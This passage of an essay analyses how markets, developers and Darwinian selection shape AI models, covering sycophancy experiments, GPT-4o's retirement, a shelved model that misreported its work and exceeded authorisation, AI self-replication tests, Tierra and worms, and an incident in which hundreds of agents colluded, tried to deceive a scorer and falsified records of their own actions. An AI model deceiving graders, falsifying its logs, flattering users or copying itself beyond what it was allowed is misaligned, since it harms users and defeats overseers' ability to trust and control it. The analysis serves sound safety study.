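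Demirer and colleagues also made a preliminary estimate of the short-run price elasticity of demand. They put it just above one, which means that a 1% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 1%. With an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would multiply usage by 2¹·¹, or about 2.14, but raise total spending by only 7%. A company that halved its price could therefore have more than twice as many copies of its model running and hardly any more money to build the next one.

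### Do users prefer flattery?

Purchases show what people choose, but not always why, so researchers have tested particular traits in experiments. They have paid most attention to *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with its users and flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters did, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

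Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a quarrel like those on the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model that the researchers had instructed to either support or criticise them. People who received support became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those the AI had criticised.

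Participants still rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that varied only what an AI said or how it said it, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy and that market forces alone are unlikely to curb it.

These experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral condition, so they might show only that people dislike an AI that tells them off. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most want to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, whereas about a third would have done so by chance. They mostly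 said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with one of the three systems every other day, and a control group used none. By the end, those who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. Over a longer period, the difference in satisfaction might grow, or people might get used to the flattery and discount it.

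Even a slight preference among users can matter under selection. If two equally good models start with the same number of users, and the flattering one grows 2% faster each month, it will have 62% of their combined users after two years. Flattery could spread faster if companies also train on users' ratings, because each model would then become more flattering while users shifted to the more flattering one.

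Part of the harm from flattery falls on people who are not customers. Someone who never gets an apology, because an AI told their friend that none was needed, cannot influence which AI the friend uses. Flattery may also harm users, but they would have to notice the harm and connect it with the AI before it affected what they bought. A firm that buys a model to check its accounts has a stronger reason to avoid flattery, since it loses money when the model approves a mistake. Market selection could therefore favour flattery in one part of the market and select against it in another.

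### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI later explained that it had begun using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. Individual users had presumably rewarded replies that pleased them, and the public then objected to the resulting model.

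GPT-4o flattered users even before the update. In the 2025 preprint of their study, Cheng and colleagues mention the backlash and note that they had tested a version from November 2024. That version sided with people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. OpenAI removed the extreme version but kept selling one that flattered users less.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

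Demand from buyers had kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. Its users did the campaigning, not the model itself, much as bumblebees pollinate Butler's red clover. But people who are attached to a model will defend it when its developer wants to replace it, so attachment could help a trait survive even if nobody designed it for that purpose. OpenAI also responded to the protests by giving GPT-5 more of what users had missed. That change may have mattered more than the delay, because a retired model leaves nothing behind unless later models take something from it.

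The retirement also shows the limits of users' influence. GPT-4o still had devoted customers in 2026, but they could not keep it running once OpenAI decided to stop. OpenAI can in principle bring it back at any time, because a company that keeps a model's files can restart it exactly as it was, which is not possible with an extinct species.

### Rejection before sale

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but it announced in late September that it would not, so buyers never got to judge the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* calls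 this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a more persistent model is more useful but may also be more inclined to carry on when it should stop and ask. This resembles Darwin's correlation of growth, in which selecting for one trait changes another. Customers would probably have welcomed the persistence immediately, but they might have taken months to discover that some of the model's reports were false.

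OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the version after GPT-6 Astra did worse than it on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI has not named. Good behaviour in one model evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in its successor, so developers have to select for it again each time.

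They can also select only for what their tests measure. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. OpenAI's own test found the opposite. The two evaluations set different tasks, so both results may be correct, but a company that had relied on OpenAI's test alone would have thought the problem solved.

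The rejection ended one variant but not its lineage, since OpenAI released a replacement within two months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional documents, coding and computer use at lower cost. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, the new model costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. By OpenAI's own figures, it also scores 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, at under a third of the cost per task.

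It is hard to say whether OpenAI was overruling its customers or anticipating what they would want. A business would not want an agent that misreports its work, so concern for quality alone could have led to the same decision. A better test would be a model that customers liked and that harmed only other people. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o comes close, but many of the people who complained about it were customers.

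OpenAI could also afford to shelve the model because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and expected to have a replacement soon. A company that had fallen behind its competitors, with nothing else to sell and no money for another attempt, would have found the same decision much harder.

### Investors and governments

Investors can keep a model on the market before customers pay enough to cover its cost. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, argues that AI companies' pricing suggests they are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. If a company earns 100 a year and spends 130, it will fail unless someone supplies the other 30. Investors who supply it for five years are deciding which models customers can choose from in that time.

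Investors are also choosing companies more than models. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from listing on the stock market. At those prices investors must be counting on many generations of models that don't exist yet. They presumably expect people and businesses to pay for those models eventually, so their money extends market selection into the future rather than replacing it. But they can be wrong for years before the market corrects them. They may also reward a company for signs of rapid progress that matter little to its current customers.

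Governments can remove a model from an entire country. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks until it had changed its privacy practices. Such interventions have so far affected where and on what terms companies sell models more than which models they build. GPT-6 Astra, for example, stayed on the market after the AI Security Institute's findings. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

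### When AI does the research

In all these cases people designed the models, and buyers, developers, investors and governments chose among them. AI is beginning to take over part of the design work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement, meaning it can speed up AI research.

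Anthropic's figure calls for some caution because the company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, and outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise. Humans also supervised the work, so "led" doesn't mean that Claude decided what Anthropic should build. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months probably reflects a real change, even if the exact numbers are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the trend will continue at that speed.

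If AI only proposed changes and people judged them all, the process would still be selective breeding, just with new variants arriving faster. But in practice, a researcher who runs a project also discards most ideas before anyone else sees them. Suppose Claude thinks of 1,000 changes to the next model, tests them and presents the best 100 to the staff, who adopt 10. Claude has then made 900 of the 990 rejections, even though people made the final decision.

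Those rejections could shape the next model in ways its developers did not intend. Claude might, for example, slightly favour changes that make a successor's writing more like its own. Staff who saw only the 100 finalists could not notice this, and buyers would see only the finished product. People would still control the budget and the computers, and could cancel the project, but they would choose only among the changes Claude had kept. Anthropic could check for this bias by having staff test a random sample of the 900 changes Claude had discarded.

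## Does any AI survive by copying itself?

AI companies decide which models to build and how many copies to run, so a model on the market doesn't have to copy itself to stay in use. Some other computer programs do survive by copying themselves.

### Tierra

The clearest case is Tierra, the digital world that Müller and colleagues give as an example of an ecosystem without breeders. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, explains how it works in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and ran it on a simulated computer. The program located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a free block of memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then began to run as well.

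The simulated memory held 60,000 instructions. Once about 375 programs and their unfinished copies had nearly filled it, the system started deleting programs, beginning with the oldest and those that made the most errors. It also occasionally changed instructions at random, which supplied variation.

Programs could not overwrite one another, but they could run one another's code, which made parasites possible. In one case, a single mutation changed a marker in the middle of a program into the marker for its end. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions, so its copies lacked the copying code. They could not reproduce alone, but they could run the copying code of a complete program nearby in memory.

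Other types followed, each exploiting or resisting the ones already there. The table gives the lengths of Ray's examples.

| Type | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Uses a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Uses its own code, and 45-instruction parasites die out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Survives alongside resistant hosts |
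| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Uses its own code, and makes parasites copy it instead of themselves |
| Social program | 61 | Reproduces only next to others like itself |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and takes over their processors |

The smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware Messenger.

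Tierra is under Darwinian selection by the three tests. The programs start their own copies, and nobody's preferences decide which ones remain. The system gives them free processor time and memory, like the spare parts around von Neumann's machine. Ray still had a great deal of influence over their evolution without choosing individual programs, because he wrote the rule for sharing out processor time. Short programs had an advantage when every program got an equal slice. When he favoured long programs instead, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions.

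When parasites became too common, they ran out of hosts close enough to use and began to die, and the hosts recovered. Ray also started a community with 20 sizes of host and turned mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he repeated this with a parasite added, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, counting the parasite.

Selection could also lead a whole community to extinction. Ray set copying errors at about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At the higher rate, about one in twelve copies of an 80-instruction program contains an error, while a 1,000-instruction program averages one error per copy. Two communities died out shortly after their most common programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray thought programs that long probably could no longer copy themselves accurately.

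### Computer worms

Tierra's programs never left their simulated computer, but a computer worm copies itself between real machines over a network. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that slowed or disabled thousands of computers, largely because it kept reinfecting the same machines. After Morris chose to release it, the worm spread without anyone deciding to make each new copy, and the computers' owners paid for the processing time.

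Worms therefore pass the same tests as Tierra's programs, but Ray wrote that they were fortunately not capable of evolving, because ordinary machine code is brittle, meaning that almost any random change breaks it. Suppose a worm makes a million copies, one copy in a thousand contains an error, and one error in ten thousand leaves a working program. The worm would then produce only 0.1 working variants on average, and most of those would probably spread no better than the original.

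Ray had to design Tierra's language to avoid this problem. It has only 32 instructions, and programs find pieces of code by searching for a matching pattern instead of going to an exact address. He used a simulated computer partly for safety. He warned that if programs evolved in real machine code, they might be difficult to eradicate because they would keep changing.

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest thing to feral AI and notes that some already mutate their own code. But these mutations usually disguise the program from antivirus software without changing its behaviour. If each copy also scrambles itself anew, it doesn't inherit a disguise that worked. New abilities generally come from people writing new versions, so the development of malware looks more like breeding by criminals than like the evolution in Tierra.

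Ray's argument depends on the changes being random. A language model can make targeted changes to a program and keep it working, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it produces new coding agents. A worm that used a language model to revise itself could therefore produce variants without nearly all of them being broken. It would need a way to run the model, which takes far more computing power than an ordinary worm uses.

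### Can AI systems copy themselves?

An AI system that copied itself without help would have to obtain its own parameters and some computing time, install itself on a new machine, and keep running. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results from simplified versions of these tasks. On 11 of the institute's 20 self-replication tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

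The institute ran the tests in closed environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. Models did best at obtaining money and computing time and worst at installing themselves and staying installed. The institute judged at the time that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model that fails some of the test tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that passes all of them might still be unable to do so.

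A success rate of 60% on separate tasks could mean a much lower rate for the whole process. A system with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The population could still grow if systems could keep trying. Suppose each system makes one attempt a week, and defenders find and delete 20% of the systems each week. Fitness is then 0.80 + 0.13 = 0.93, so 100 systems would fall to about three after fifty weeks. If defenders deleted only 5% a week, fitness would be 1.08 and 100 systems would become about 4,700. Whether AI could spread this way depends as much on how well people detect it as on its skill.

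Models have improved considerably since the summer of 2025, as the Epoch AI scores show, so the institute's judgment about real conditions may no longer hold. Open models also make one of the steps much easier, because anyone can download their parameters. The institute reported that open models were about four to eight months behind closed ones, so a skill that first appears in a closed model may soon appear in an open one.

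### Ability, copying and selection

A system that can copy itself will not necessarily do so. The institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Models have copied themselves in experiments, including some that Müller and colleagues cite. But when a model copies itself because a researcher told it to, the decision is the researcher's, so by the first test the copying is no more Darwinian than production at a robot plant filling an order.

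Even if AI systems started copying themselves without being told to, they would evolve only if they also met Lewontin's conditions. Tierra meets all of them, but Morris's worm spread widely without meeting the condition of variation, because every copy had the same code.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test because hundreds of AI agents worked together on something nobody had asked for. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done.

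OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure their skill at computer security. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. About 700 eventually took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

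The commenter who raised this attack as an objection to Boudry described the agents' behaviour as "functional self-preservation and replication strategies". But the agents came from OpenAI's experiments, and OpenAI supplied the computing time. More agents took part as they discovered the message board and as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. How much an agent contributed to the attack did not affect how many copies of it there were.

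The agents did pass on information, however. The agent that founded the main message board gave a file of its research to a newcomer with the same task and named the newcomer its successor. The successor later coordinated hundreds of other agents. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received assignments from the successor, directly or through other agents. A method for falsifying the record of an agent's own actions also spread, and about 7% of the agents studied eventually used it.

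Inheritance and selection did occur, but among notes and techniques. Agents proposed different methods, tried them and passed on the ones that seemed to work, so some spread while others disappeared. This fits Price's broad definition of selection. It also resembles culture. Moravec thought culture still depended on living people, but this small body of knowledge grew and changed for several days without anyone deliberately maintaining it, although OpenAI still had to keep launching and running the agents.

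The agents also took risks for one another, which is further evidence against a simple story of selfish survival. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the task, because the results would help the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. In Tierra, social programs evolved after hyper-parasites had made the population genetically similar, which Ray regarded as the right condition for cooperation. Many of OpenAI's agents ran on the same model and were as closely related as programs can be. But they had probably learned to cooperate in training, rather than descending from groups that had multiplied by cooperating.

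Selection among the agents themselves may have played a part in how training produced the behaviour, which METR's investigation did not cover. If a training run rewarded an agent for a result it obtained by cheating with others, gradient descent would make this kind of cheating more likely in the next version of the model, and OpenAI might run thousands of copies of that version. The cheating would then have spread through the developer's choices, much as breeders can spread a trait they don't want. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May. However, the July attack took place during an evaluation, which measures a model without normally changing it, and by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer.

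### Agents that pay for themselves

An agent that had to earn the cost of its computing time, and stopped running when its money ran out, would come closer to combining market and Darwinian selection. Agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market could go bankrupt in this way, but a program outside the agents decided which ones to copy. Miller and Drexler's "direct market" would let successful programs buy copies of themselves.

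The UK AI Security Institute found that models were better at obtaining money and computing time than at installing themselves and staying in place. This suggests that an agent might be able to pay its running costs before it could reproduce. It would then persist as long as it earned enough, without producing descendants.

Tools that let AI agents handle money are already spreading. The institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, newly published interfaces increasingly let AI carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. These findings don't show how many agents use the interfaces or whether any agent keeps what it earns.

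Whether an AI spreads by copying itself depends a great deal on who keeps its earnings. Suppose 1,000 equally useful agents each earn $110 a month and pay $100 for computing. 990 give the remaining $10 to their owners, while ten keep it and spend it on new copies, each of which costs $100 to start. The number of agents that keep their earnings would grow by 10% a month. If there were enough customers for all of them, they would number about 3,000 after five years and make up three-quarters of the total. As with Hanson's eager and reluctant uploads, customers would have paid for the copies without choosing between the two kinds of agent.

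Such agents would need customers only as a source of money for computing time, and they could steal that money instead. Owners could also prevent the growth by collecting the profits or closing the agent's account. An agent would be under Darwinian selection only if it controlled the money and could use it to make copies against its owner's wishes.

### Personas that users pass on

A chatbot can also seem to spread when its users copy text from one conversation to another. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) draws on a search of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. Users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct character, or persona. Many of these personas, which Lopez calls Spiral Personas, wrote at length about spirals, consciousness and the rights of AI, and users began posting this material online. Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before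 January 2025, then a sharp increase around the start of April.

Users passed on two kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts that bring out a similar persona in another user's chatbot. "Spores" are longer records of one persona that let a user continue with it in a new conversation or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half brought out such a persona. Some users also published long manifestos, hoping that companies would train future models on them.

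The copying is real, but a person has to do some of it. When this harms the user, the persona may be deliberately using people, or the text may simply happen to encourage them to spread it. Lopez considers both explanations and thinks the second is mostly what happens. A chain letter works the same way. It cannot plan, but a version that frightens more readers into sending it on will become more common.

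*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, argues that a pattern of text is being copied and the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind even if the text behind it had spread by exploiting people. The essay also predicts that the harm will depend on how the text spreads. If it relies on a long relationship with one user, that user has to stay reasonably well. If it relies on public posts, the user needs to function only long enough to post. Text that spreads by entering training data no longer needs the user once it is online, and text that passed directly between AI systems would not depend on its effect on people.

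A commenter on Lopez's essay objected that the analogy with parasites leaves out what users believe. People who think they have met a conscious being in distress have an understandable reason to help it, just as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Lopez replied that something can be parasitic even if people spread it with good motives. Both can be right, but the users' beliefs matter for identifying the selector. People decide to post a seed because of what they think it is, and it would stop spreading if they changed their minds. That resembles unconscious breeding, except that the seed's text helps form the beliefs that lead people to copy it.

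The spread of Spiral Personas also depends on the chatbot, as a small calculation shows. In *Parasitic AI*, the non-profit CivAI estimates that about 30% of Spiral Personas went on to start a project, such as spreading seeds or founding an online community. Suppose that every project spreads seeds and leads ten people to try one, and that half of those attempts produce a Spiral Persona. Each project then leads to 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 new ones, so the number of projects grows. If a company changed its model so that only a quarter of attempts worked, each project would lead to 0.75 new ones and the spread would die out. Not all projects spread seeds, and the figure of ten is invented, but a modest change to a model could determine whether the spread continues.

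The timing suggests the model mattered. Nearly all the cases Lopez found began with GPT-4o. She suspects an update in late March 2025 caused the sharp rise, and she saw the activity decline from August, when OpenAI temporarily removed the model. She also thinks GPT-4o often produced such personas without a seed, and some users were upset to find that other people had received the same "insights". Personas that arise separately are alike because they come from the same model, not because one descends from another, so selection between seeds would explain little about them.

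Lopez collected her cases by hand from people who posted in public, so we can't use them to estimate how common the personas were or how many came from seeds. *Persona Parasitology* proposes a test that doesn't require a full count. If selection is strong, distinct variants should appear, each suited to a different way of spreading or a different kind of user. According to the essay, it would be evidence against strong selection if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026. But variety alone would not prove that selection was strong, because users might write different seeds for different chatbots. Researchers would also have to trace which seeds people had adapted from which, and check whether the seeds with the most descendants shared features that the others lacked.
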